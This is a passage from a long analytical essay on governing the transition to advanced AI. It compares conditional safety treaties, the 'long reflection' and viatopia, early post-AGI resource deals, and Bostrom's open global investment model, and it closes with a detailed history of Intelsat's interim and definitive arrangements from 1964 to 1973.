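MacAskill and MIRI would both stop frontier development before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) instead proposes a conditional treaty, which would allow development to continue unless a model failed its tests. To be effective, the treaty would need to include at least the US and China.

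Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their security and risk management. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would evaluate each model at intervals during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure that work on the model paused. An international research institute would not be exempt, so a project like MacAskill's would probably face the same tests.

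The institutes would choose the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues list earlier proposals for international agreements that start regulating at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

Governments should find a conditional treaty easier to sign than a general halt, because those that think AI is safe will expect few pauses. But such a treaty relies on tests to decide when to pause, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make these tests valid, reliable and comprehensive. They quote the UK's AI institute as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

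Finke's paper gives an example of how a good test result can mislead. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

The proposal is also unclear about inconclusive results. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but governments have to pause it only if the institutes determine that it does. Often the institutes will be unable to show whether the risk is acceptable. If doubt is enough to stop a model, the treaty might work much like MIRI's halt. If doubt is not enough, developers could continue with models that nobody can show to be safe.

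MIRI would also prefer to set limits based on what a model can do, but argues that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Tests can detect a dangerous ability only after the model exists.

The designs also differ in their default rules:

| Design | What is provisional | What it leaves undecided | If nobody agrees on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's convention | The one-month pause | Who appoints the panel, how delegates vote, how to enforce the treaties | The US can resume after a month |
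| MIRI's agreement | The halt, until superintelligence is safe to build | The test for lifting it, and who controls superintelligence afterwards | The halt continues |
| Finke's five-year limit | The limit on training | The conditions for relaxing it | The limit ends |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | The pause on a particular model | The threshold, the acceptable level of risk, when a pause ends | Development continues unless the institutes find an unacceptable risk |

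Under MIRI's agreement, anyone who wants to resume development has to persuade both the US and China. Under Finke's limit or MacAskill's convention, a country that wants to resume can wait, and those who want to keep the pause have to persuade others. MIRI's default is safer if the greatest danger is building superintelligence too soon, but it would also let either government keep the restrictions in place worldwide after the danger had passed, and other countries would have no vote.

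## The case for a long reflection before power and resources are divided

MIRI's draft does not settle who would control superintelligence after the halt, or what they would use it for. MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord argue that people should put off the largest decisions of this kind, possibly for centuries, until they have a much better idea of what is valuable. They call this period the long reflection.

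In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed a three-phase strategy for humanity, and *What is existential security?* quotes the main passages. Humanity would first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction, permanent collapse or permanent dystopia is low and stays low. The long reflection would come next, and only then would people start on what Ord calls achieving our potential.

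MacAskill gave a similar account in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes. He wants people to be safe from catastrophe and to debate what a flourishing society would be before they lock in values or spread to other stars. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, his examples of lock-in include a world government and a dominant AGI that follows fixed rules. He also worries about early space settlement because the first settlers' laws could determine who may use other worlds.

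Ordinary life would go on during the reflection. People could still do minor things and anything they were already confident was good. They would hold back only from actions that might be major and permanent mistakes.

### How long it would last

Proposed lengths for the long reflection range from centuries to a million years. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) and the EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* collect most of them, including those from Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, and the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre.

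| Who proposed it | Year | Length |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, in one interview | 2018 | 10,000 years, or tens of thousands |
| MacAskill, in another interview | 2018 | Perhaps a million years |
| Global Priorities Institute | 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years |
| Wei Dai | 2019 | Thousands or millions of years |
| Ord | 2020 | Centuries or more |
| MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* | 2022 | Many centuries |
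| MacAskill, in an essay on superintelligence | 2026 | Perhaps not very long |

Estimates of how long the reflection would take are rough guesses, but the length matters because a longer reflection requires a lower risk of catastrophe per century. If that risk stayed at 1 percent per century, a 500-year reflection would have about a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a 10,000-year reflection would have a 63 percent chance. People would have to hold the risk to about one in a million per century to keep the total risk over a million years down to 1 percent.

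Ord's answer is to keep reducing the risk. If it started at 1 percent per century and fell by a tenth every century, the total risk would stay below 10 percent however long people waited.

### The argument for waiting

MacAskill starts from past moral errors. Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics very seriously, yet he defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good lives without it. People today probably hold some views that later generations will find just as abominable, and they don't know which ones. If they designed a permanent settlement now, they would build those errors into it.

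The losses from a delay would be small by comparison. In one of the 2018 interviews, MacAskill said that Earth had half a billion to a billion years left and that the stars would burn for far longer. A delay of ten thousand years would take up the same fraction of a billion years as seven hours of an 80-year life. Some resources would be lost, because stars use up their fuel and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, but most would remain.

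The case for a long reflection depends mainly on whether the waiting period would be safe, as a rough calculation shows. If the future could last a billion years and its value is proportional to its length, a million-year delay loses 0.1 percent of that value. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it makes the rest of the future just over 0.1 percent better. But if it also brings a 1 percent chance of losing everything, perhaps because someone seizes power while the others are debating, the expected loss from that risk is ten times the loss from the delay itself.

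Lukas Gloor, who writes about preventing suffering, thinks people rely too much on the hope that wiser descendants will sort things out. He argues that if careful and modest altruists end up in charge, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. He expects most future suffering to come from events passing a point of no return before such people have any control. His argument is a good reason to take the dangers on the way to a long reflection seriously, but it doesn't count against having one.

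MacAskill has also considered dividing everything at the start. Ten billion people might each get a ten-billionth of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and then trade. He thought the outcome would be pretty good, but that many of the owners might fail to find the correct answer to ethics, if there is one.

### Viatopia

In January 2026, MacAskill proposed a broader goal in Forethought's *Viatopia*. A viatopia is a society that has not settled on its final form but is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, whatever those turn out to be. He compares it to high ground, which adventurers lost in the wilderness can sensibly climb for a view before they know where they are going.

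He contrasts this with designing a perfect society, which people have repeatedly got wrong, and with fixing urgent problems one at a time. The piecemeal approach gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. It cannot settle, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to reduce the danger.

A viatopia would have things that are useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible and help better arguments win over time. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. Another is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue different ideals, anyone can leave, and no community can impose its ideal on the rest. A viatopia therefore need not involve a single worldwide inquiry or last long.

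In a footnote to the forum version of the essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), MacAskill defines "viatopia" more exactly. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. By this measure, a society with even odds of the best feasible future and a worthless one would qualify, which seems too generous. For people who reject such numbers, MacAskill offers a stricter test that requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one.

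David Mathers, a reader, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be any better at describing viatopia. One possible answer is that people can often agree on a procedure even when they disagree about the result. When MacAskill was interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, the host compared viatopia to a constitutional convention for a new country. MacAskill liked the comparison and added that the American founders had locked in a method that still allowed debate and change.

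He now also relies less on agreement about values. In 2018 he hoped that people with different values could find a goal they all supported, though he acknowledged that they might have to compromise. By 2026 he considered compromise the most promising route. He said that many people have no interest in examining their values, and that some might use future technology to shield their beliefs from challenge.

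In the compromise MacAskill has in mind, people who care mostly about Earth could look after nearby resources, while people who want as many happy lives as possible could settle distant stars. Each group might get almost everything it wanted. But this requires power to be widely spread, and MacAskill's biggest worry is that some groups would use threats to force concessions from others. If he is right about compromise, the second stage would be largely a negotiation, and a group that lost its bargaining power during the first stage could do badly no matter how good its arguments were.

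### Hanson's objection: world government and stagnation

The economist Robin Hanson calls the long reflection "a spectacularly bad idea" in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). Schubert's *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (2021) quotes his main argument.

Hanson points out that irreversible change is common and usually comes from millions of people making small, related choices rather than from one dramatic decision. Within a few decades, the combined effect is so broad that reversing it would take enormous effort. Preventing this sort of drift for centuries would require governments to control a great deal of ordinary life, whereas preventing nuclear war requires them to control only a few exceptional dangers. Hanson says such an arrangement would deserve the name "world government".

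One reader of Schubert's post gave a good example. Governments could hardly fund research into Alzheimer's and ageing but ban any treatment that let people live past 120, and keep the ban for thousands of years while philosophers discussed whether a society of ageless people was desirable.

Hanson also fears that the reflection would never end. People would get used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal. He accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, which is much closer to the pauses that MacAskill and Finke propose for AI.

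In his 2022 review of MacAskill's book on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that deliberation by experts has probably done little to change values so far. He complains that MacAskill doesn't consider the risk that a central power strong enough to protect a long reflection could itself freeze values. He also doubts that one AI system would suddenly take over the world, or that software would keep the same values just because it can last indefinitely. If he is right, AI is unlikely to freeze values in this way, and a long reflection meant to prevent that would create a serious danger of its own.

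Several of Schubert's readers replied that the alternatives could be worse, since AI might kill everyone or economic competition might wear away most of what people value. Another suggested forbidding only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. Someone answered that with unlimited resources, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. A useful rule would therefore have to forbid some changes that could be undone, but only with vast resources, and somebody would have to set the threshold.

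Other readers noted that societies barely changed for most of human history and that many people dislike change. Both facts make a static society easier to imagine, but they also make people more likely to refuse to leave one.

### Stocker's objection: can safety come first?

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) questions the order of Ord's phases because he doubts that people could remove the risks of extinction and vast suffering before making any consequential decisions. According to the EA Forum Wiki, getting rid of nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require irreversible choices about space settlement, global governance and the enhancement of human minds. Ord and MacAskill want to save such choices for the reflection.

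Stocker also doubts that a reflection could last 10,000 years without harming people or the environment. He suspects that moral philosophy depends on the circumstances people live in, so a society kept apart from normal pressures might do it badly. MacAskill partly meets this concern by favouring political experiments and cultural diversity. However, an experiment big enough for people to learn much about a new way of living might be hard to reverse.

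Stocker still doubts whether there is a single best future to discover. This doubt weakens the hope that everyone will converge on one, but it matters much less for MacAskill's compromise, which lets different groups pursue different futures.

Some defenders would drop the strict sequence. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) quotes Owen Cotton-Barratt, who suggests that reflection could be ongoing, with people taking up new questions as they arise. Ord's version already allows for this, since he says people need not finish reflecting before they move on, as long as they are confident enough about their broad aim before each bold step that might be irreversible.

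This is probably the best reply to Stocker, because people could then treat major safety measures as the first such steps. But it gives up much of the protection a separate phase would offer. Without a general rule that everyone must wait, each group can claim that its own next step has had enough thought.

### A shorter or less centralised reflection

MacAskill now argues that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might not take long in calendar time. A shorter reflection would make the world government Hanson warns about less of a threat, because that government would have less time to become normal.

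A short reflection is hard to reconcile with another of MacAskill's views, though. In 2018 he called it reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted them to supply arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people made the judgements. At most, people would hand over decisions gradually, perhaps over a very long time. AI might produce centuries' worth of moral philosophy in a month, but billions of people would still need time to understand it, argue about it and change their minds. A short reflection would probably leave most of the judging to AI or a few people.

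AI advisers could also distort the debate. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that even after developers remove the worst flattery, AI systems might still reinforce their users' political and ethical views. A handful of people at AI companies now decide how the systems handle this.

Wei Dai raised a deeper problem in reply to MacAskill's essay. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they would also disagree about whether the better ones were winning. Dai thinks a solution would need at least a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about philosophical questions that was convincing enough for everyone to accept.

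A decentralised reflection would avoid some of this, since no central body would have to judge the arguments. Communities would try out different ways of living, and people could move to the communities they preferred. But communities would still need protection from each other. MacAskill warned in *What We Owe the Future* that without restrictions, the ideologies with the greatest military power would suppress the rest. He also suggested international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous.

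### The rules against early grabs

MacAskill's lock-in paradox is that people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Someone has to define what counts as grabbing power or resources before the reflection is over, watch for attempts, and be strong enough to stop the most powerful offender. Agreeing on all that already settles a good part of who holds power.

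Self-replicating space probes show how demanding enforcement could be. A single small probe might reach another star system, use its materials to build more probes and fortify the system against latecomers. If nobody could catch the probe after launch, the enforcers would have to inspect everyone able to build one throughout the reflection. The enforcers would be hard to remove and could seize power or resources themselves.

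The rules for a long reflection would favor some groups over others. A freeze on claims to space resources, for instance, would suit those who already have the most power on Earth. People who want to fill the universe with life as soon as possible would lose something with each year of delay. Believers who are sure they already know the truth would see little point in waiting. The drafters would also have to decide at the outset whose reflection counts.

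Ord acknowledges the tension. He proposes locking in a few constraints to avoid much greater lock-in later, and making even these very difficult to overturn rather than permanent, as in many constitutions. This allows the rules to be corrected, but it also means that anyone planning a power grab could do it legally if they first won enough support to change the rules.

MacAskill would rather have no lock-in than lock in open-minded values, according to a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023). The long reflection makes lock-in hard to avoid, because rules that could reliably protect open-mindedness for centuries would come close to locking it in.

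### Who could declare it over

The reflection would end most clearly if people widely agreed on what is valuable and how to achieve it. Failing that, they might stop once their remaining views were compatible enough for them to share the resources peacefully. Perhaps neither will ever happen, so another test for when to stop would be useful.

Governments could set a date for the reflection to end, but nobody knows how much time the questions need. They could instead measure how often new arguments still change people's minds, and end the reflection when this became rare. But people would also have stopped changing their minds in the stagnant society that Hanson fears.

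Neither Ord nor MacAskill says who would make the decision. Ord suggests requiring a large supermajority for choices that would close off many others. With a two-thirds threshold, just over a third of voters could prolong the reflection indefinitely. A simple majority would avoid that, but it could commit everyone to an irreversible choice that most people later regretted. South Africa's negotiators prepared for a milder form of deadlock by setting a lower threshold if the first attempt failed and a new election followed, though the Assembly passed its text without needing it. A long reflection could do something similar, perhaps by lowering a very high threshold a little each generation.

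A long reflection would also need a default rule for what happens if people cannot agree. As Ord and MacAskill describe it, they would go on waiting, much as the halt would continue under MIRI's draft. They could instead agree in advance on a fallback, such as MacAskill's equal shares of the universe. But anyone who expected to do better from an equal share than from a negotiated settlement would then have a reason to stall, and the parties would have to agree, before the reflection began, on how to divide everything.

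## The case for settling the rules now or not centralising at all

There is a good argument for settling at least part of the division early, even if a long reflection postpones the rest. Countries that do not yet know who will lead in AI can agree on fairer terms than the eventual winner would accept. Other critics of staging want no founding agreement and would leave AGI to companies with shareholders all over the world.

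### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes the fullest case for an early deal, comparing it to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy, but only if they sign it before lightning strikes the house.

Suppose the US and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which would give the winner 10,000 units of resources and leave the loser with 1. Suppose also that both governments care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each would then swap its gamble for a guaranteed 100 units, which is halfway between 1 and 10,000 on that scale. An equal split would give each 5,000.

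More generally, a country with probability *p* of winning would accept any guarantee above 10⁴ᵖ units. The gain from a deal is whatever remains of the 10,000 after both sides have received their minimum. It shrinks as one side pulls ahead:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
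| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Once the leader's chance passes about 92 percent, it would turn down an equal split.

Waiting shrinks the gain from settling on average, though a country that is behind might prefer to wait in the hope that its luck will turn. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning, waiting a year for news that is equally likely to move that chance to 81 or 99 percent cuts the expected gain from 6,016 units to about 4,570. If the leader still wants to hold out for better terms, the other side can offer it a larger share for signing early, and both still gain.

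These results depend heavily on how much the governments dislike risk. If they valued resources in proportion to the amount, an even chance of winning would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, and a deal would gain them nothing. A deal also requires them to agree roughly on the odds. If each believed it had a 95 percent chance of winning, each would demand more than 6,300 of the 10,000 units.

An early deal is therefore most promising if both governments think the race is close and expect the winner to take nearly everything. They may not believe this at present. If, as MacAskill expects, American leaders see AI as something like electricity, they will not see the race as a great gamble that a deal could insure them against.

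Forethought also considers a deal that the parties would renegotiate in stages, perhaps covering only the resources they could use within 20 years. It argues that whoever is stronger at the renewal date will get better terms, which removes much of the benefit of agreeing early, and that both sides may race to strengthen their position as the date approaches. Any staged settlement that leaves the division of power to the second stage has the same weaknesses. Until then, whoever holds power under the interim arrangement can use it to prepare for the negotiation.

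The obvious objection is that the winner may not keep its word. A reader of the newsletter version, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, commented that powerful countries have often broken deals they made when they were weaker. This is a serious problem, but it doesn't favour staging, because a country that would break an early promise to share power would probably also ignore a deadline for giving it up.

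### MacAskill's reply

In his Forethought note on the one-month convention, MacAskill says "the most compelling major alternative" to his plan is to write substantive rules as soon as possible. He accepts that even fairly minimal rules might discourage racing and the theft of model weights.

He would still rather wait, because delegates would then have better AI to help them think and a clearer idea of what was coming. More people would also have realised that an intelligence explosion might be near. He expects a planned convention would lead governments to write more rules in advance, so the two options differ less than they seem to.

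These are strong reasons to wait before writing rules for weapons that don't exist yet, but much weaker reasons to wait before deciding how to divide power. By the time the delegates can see how things will turn out, they will probably also see who is winning, and the people who have become aware of the intelligence explosion will include those who expect to gain most from it.

However, people can also sign away a great deal before they understand what it is worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Governments that divided up the Sun's energy today might understand the value of their claims just as poorly.

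### Which problems can wait

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse address the view that people should concentrate on aligning superintelligence and let it solve everything else. They agree that some problems can wait, but they favour preparing now when a problem will arrive before AI can help with it, or when a good opportunity to deal with it will close before then.

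Drug discovery can mostly wait, because if AI is about to make the search for new medicines much faster, extra manual searching today will only matter until that AI arrives. Nanotechnology will probably come late too, though MacAskill and Moorhouse would still like a few people to become experts in it now.

Limits on who can seize power are more urgent. Almost everyone in the US might now agree that no person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain massive power from AI, those people will have more reason to oppose such limits and more means of doing so. They might also use AI to seize power before superintelligence exists, and then control the superintelligence that others had hoped would restore the balance of power.

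The first country to build a large industry in space could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone, because Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if international law clearly forbade taking control in this way, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. Governments would have to write that law early, but they could decide later who gets which stars. They could forbid probes from leaving the Solar System without wide approval, and use the extra time to work out a fair division with the help of superintelligence.

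The test is useful for finding urgent questions but not for answering them. An early rule is worth having if it is likely to be better than what the eventual winner would impose. That seems very plausible for a ban on coups, and much less so for a detailed code of rights for digital beings, since nobody yet knows which AI systems, if any, are conscious.

### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes an alternative with no founding agreement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments anywhere could buy shares in them. Existing corporate, property and tax law would largely determine who controlled the companies and who benefited.

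The host government, probably the US, would regulate the companies and could block a dangerous product or halt development. It would promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Governments could add treaties later, but the arrangement could start without them.

In Bostrom's example with a single company, even China could buy shares, with each country limited to perhaps 20 percent. Some shares would carry one vote and others 10 or 1,000, and those with more votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. The company could also spread its data centres across several countries, or fit them with switches that let a group of foreign governments turn them off if the US broke its promises.

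Bostrom argues mainly that his model is practical. The AI industry already roughly resembles it, so current owners and staff would resist it less than nationalisation or a new international body, and private investors could supply most of the money. A treaty organisation might take years to set up, whereas Algon estimates in *Open Global Investment* (2025), a comparison of the models, that Bostrom's would take months. If AGI is only two or three years away, that difference could be reason enough to choose Bostrom's model.

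He compares his model with three others:

- **The Manhattan Project**, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. An AGI project of this kind would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people and give rivals more reason to race.
- **CERN**, the European physics laboratory. A project with staff from all over the world would find it hard to keep secrets, and might be too slow to compete with companies.
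- **Intelsat**. This is the closest to Bostrom's model, because members invested money and earned a return. But he also wants private shareholders, since rich and powerful people with their own money in the project would have a reason to defend it against seizure.

American law gives some support to his preference for property rights over treaties. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, but the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, including foreign-owned property in the US. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from nuclear technology the two countries had developed together, despite wartime agreements between Roosevelt and Churchill.

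However, compensation would not restore influence. A foreign government that lost its shares in the company that built superintelligence might get its money back, but it would no longer have a vote.

Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than it sounds. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for global share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. For a national American project it would be 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because everyone else would have nothing.

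This point is fair against a national project but weak against a coalition. The nine founders of MacAskill's proposed project have about 9 percent of the world's population, so by the same method they would score about 0.91 if all their citizens had equal stakes. The figures for share ownership are also a poor guide to control. If founders held 1 percent of the shares with 1,000 votes each, and all other shares had one vote, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom offers his vote numbers only as an illustration and would like voting power to be widely spread, but the model doesn't guarantee that.

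*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* sorts objections to the Open Global Investment model into three groups. Some critics think the model won't work, because China does not reliably protect foreign investors and even the US may be unable to make a credible promise. Bostrom replies that strong demand for American financial products such as bonds suggests investors still trust the US to keep its financial commitments. But owning shares does not guarantee access to the technology. The US administration has already restricted access to some new AI models, so foreign shareholders might earn dividends from AI they are not allowed to use.

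Other critics say the model does too little about rogue AI and misuse, and does not work towards a pause. Bostrom thinks governments could add rules for most of these problems, but accepts that people who want a pause need a different proposal.

Wei Dai objects that Bostrom's model would reward founders and early investors for making an existential catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that it might be bad to punish people retroactively for responding to the incentives society gave them. The model would allow higher taxes, as long as they did not approach 100 percent.

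Bostrom intends open global investment to be transitional, but it includes no date or procedure for moving to something better. Investors will buy shares only if they trust governments' promise not to confiscate them, and the more firmly governments bind themselves to that promise, the harder it will be to redistribute wealth and power later. The model could therefore settle much of their final distribution without any negotiation.

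The case for open investment would be stronger if AI improved gradually and several companies stayed close enough that none could dominate. It would also help if American courts upheld foreign shareholders' rights in a serious dispute over AI. The case would be much weaker if one company pulled far ahead or the US forced foreign shareholders to sell.

### A few rules early and the rest later

The parties can agree early and still proceed in stages if they begin by settling only the questions that cannot wait, as South Africa's negotiators did with the Constitutional Principles.

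A small early promise could bring much of the benefit of a full division. Suppose the US and China agreed only that each would keep at least 10 percent of future resources. Even if the winner took all the rest, Forethought's assumptions about risk imply that each side's position at even odds would be worth 3,000 guaranteed units, compared with 100 for no deal and 5,000 for an equal split. A leader would accept the 10 percent floor until its chance of winning reached about 98 percent, so this deal would remain acceptable for longer than an equal split. The two sides could divide the other 80 percent in the second stage.

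Some rules could also be agreed now and take effect later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest limits on space resources that would apply only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* recommends a conditional treaty, like the one Scholefield and colleagues propose, partly because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Governments that expect it in two years and those that expect it in ten could both sign.

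Early deals can also include safeguards against mistakes. Forethought suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can commit, and letting a future AI model that the parties agree on cancel a deal it judges they made unwisely. The second safeguard is risky between great powers, because the side that regretted the deal would have a strong incentive to influence the model.

The mixed view depends on keeping the early list short. Negotiators could test this now by trying to agree on one or two items, such as a ban on probes leaving the Solar System. If they agreed within a year or so, that would be good evidence for settling a few rules early. If the short list took as long to negotiate as a full settlement would, staging would save little time. If AGI were also close, open investment might be the only one of these plans that anyone could put in place before it arrived.

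## Will the leading power give up control on schedule? Intelsat, 1964 to 1973

A plan to settle a few rules early and the rest later works only if the strongest party still cooperates at the second stage. The most encouraging precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The US controlled Intelsat under interim rules from 1964 and gave up that control under definitive rules that took effect in 1973, three years later than planned.

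### The bargain of 1964

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the US could win the space race. They recommended a Moon landing and a worldwide satellite system. The US led in communications satellites, and its government hoped that serving developing countries would help keep them from becoming communist. In August 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to set up the system with other countries.

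Shifflet's 1985 master's thesis, *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and INTELSAT*, reports that COMSAT first wanted to own the whole system and lease channels to foreign telephone agencies. The Europeans refused. Most international calls crossed the North Atlantic, so the system could hardly cover its costs without European participation, and the Europeans gained leverage by negotiating as a bloc. But they lacked the technology to build a rival system. They accepted American control on condition that it be temporary, and the parties signed on 20 August 1964, only two years after Congress had acted.

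### One decision under the interim rules

The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 19 founding members and gives each a quota. A member's quota was both its percentage of the costs and its number of votes on the governing committee. Forethought puts the American quota at 60.1 percent, but the annex to the agreement gives 61.0.

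Newcomers could hold at most 17 percent between them, so the founders would always keep at least 83 percent of their original quotas. For the US that meant a floor of about 50.6 percent, close to the 50.5 percent that Forethought reports. (If the US had started at 60.1 percent, it could have fallen just below half.)

Ordinary questions needed only a simple majority, so the US could win them alone as long as members with another 8.5 points attended. The US also needed the support of members with 12.5 points for fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, the main budgets, launches and any contract worth more than $500,000. If the committee had not decided within 60 days, the 12.5 points fell to 8.5 for some decisions about the first satellites and basic global coverage, which the members hoped to achieve in late 1967.

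Suppose that soon after the signing, COMSAT recommended an American firm for a $10 million contract to build satellites for global coverage. The US would need 73.5 votes in the first 60 days and 69.5 after that.

| Members in favour | Votes | First 60 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | 61.0 | Fails | Fails |
| US, Canada and Australia | 67.5 | Fails | Fails |
| US, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
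| US, UK and Canada | 73.15 | Fails | Passes |
| US, UK and West Germany | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |

The Europeans could therefore delay the contract by two months but could not stop it if Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with the US. The US had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. The three had exactly 8.5 votes between them, so once newcomers diluted the quotas, the US would also have needed the vote of at least one more small member.

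The committee decided most matters unanimously. But the United States had more influence than the voting rules gave it, because COMSAT, which cast the American votes, also managed the system. COMSAT recommended the type of satellite, drew up the budgets and placed the contracts. According to Shifflet, the committee rarely overruled it.

American firms also got most of the work. Foreign firms' share of the contracts was zero for the first generation of satellites, 2.3 percent for the second and 4.6 percent for the third. A European aerospace association complained that Europe supplied 28 percent of Intelsat's capital and received less than 4 percent of its spending. By the late 1960s, the Europeans had strong reasons to want the second stage.

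### What the US had promised

Under Article IX of the 1964 agreement, the committee had to report on definitive arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the US then had three months to convene a conference. The parties would "seek to ensure" that new rules were in force by 1 January 1970.

The new rules had to respect four principles. They had to keep the aims of the 1964 preamble, which included a single global system. Membership had to be open to every country in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. The rules also had to protect the members' investments and let all parties help determine general policy.

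The US had promised to negotiate but had not promised any particular result, so it was not obliged to give up its majority or replace COMSAT. Article IX even required the committee to consider making the interim arrangements permanent.

Article XV kept the interim rules in force until the definitive arrangements replaced them, with no expiry date and no penalty for missing the 1970 target. This default favoured the US, which would keep its majority for as long as the parties disagreed. The members planned a tribunal for legal disputes, but the agreement gave it no power to impose a final settlement. Any member could leave with three months' notice, though it would then have no say in the only global system.

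### Three conferences and a close finish

The committee delivered its report in December 1968 and the US opened the first conference on 24 February 1969, both on time. The head of the American delegation thought one conference would be enough. Abbott Washburn, who later took over the delegation, said in *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985) that the talks lasted 27 months.

By the second conference, in February and March 1970, the parties still disagreed widely. Japan and Australia then proposed a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. The final conference began in April 1971, and the parties agreed on a text in May.

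The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) opened for signature on 20 August. It could enter into force only if two-thirds of the member states, together holding at least two-thirds of the quotas, approved it. The US held more than half of the quotas, so it could have blocked the agreement by not approving it.

The text also had to take effect within 18 months of opening for signature, and it could do so only 60 days after the last necessary approval. This gave governments until about 22 December 1972 to approve it. On 15 December, President Nixon announced in *Statement on Receiving Necessary Ratifications* (1972) that enough of them had done so. The United Nations lists several approvals in the final weeks, including Iran's on 12 December and Jamaica's on 14 December. If governments had missed the deadline, the interim rules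 would have stayed in force and the members would probably have had to reopen the text for signature or negotiate again.

### What the US gave up

| | Interim rules | Definitive rules |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61 percent at first, with a floor of about 50.6 | At most 40 percent |
| Important decisions | The US plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 for some after 60 days | Two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or all governors except three |
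| Manager | COMSAT | COMSAT until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Separate regional systems | Contrary to the aim of a single system | Allowed after consultation |

The US share of the votes fell from 61 to 40 percent, and the US also lost its power to block decisions alone. Under the definitive rules, a board of governors ran Intelsat, and each governor represented a large member or a group of smaller ones. With 40 percent of the votes, the US could still prevent a two-thirds majority. But a proposal also passed if all except three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes, so the US needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking anything. It also lost its veto over amendments, because 85 percent of the member states could now adopt them without US consent.

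The US gave up management much more slowly. COMSAT kept managing the satellites under a six-year contract until early 1979, more than 14 years after the interim agreement, though from the end of 1976 at the latest it had to answer to an international Director General. Even after 1979, Intelsat had to contract out as much technical work as practicable, and Washburn expected this to give COMSAT a role for a long time.

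No article of the 1964 interim agreement banned regional systems, although Forethought describes them as disallowed under the interim rules. The preamble did call for a single system, and the US wanted to keep it to one. Under the definitive rules, countries that wanted a separate international system had to consult the other members about technical interference and economic harm to Intelsat. The members could only make recommendations. Washburn recalled a long argument over whether to add sanctions for countries that ignored them, but none were added.

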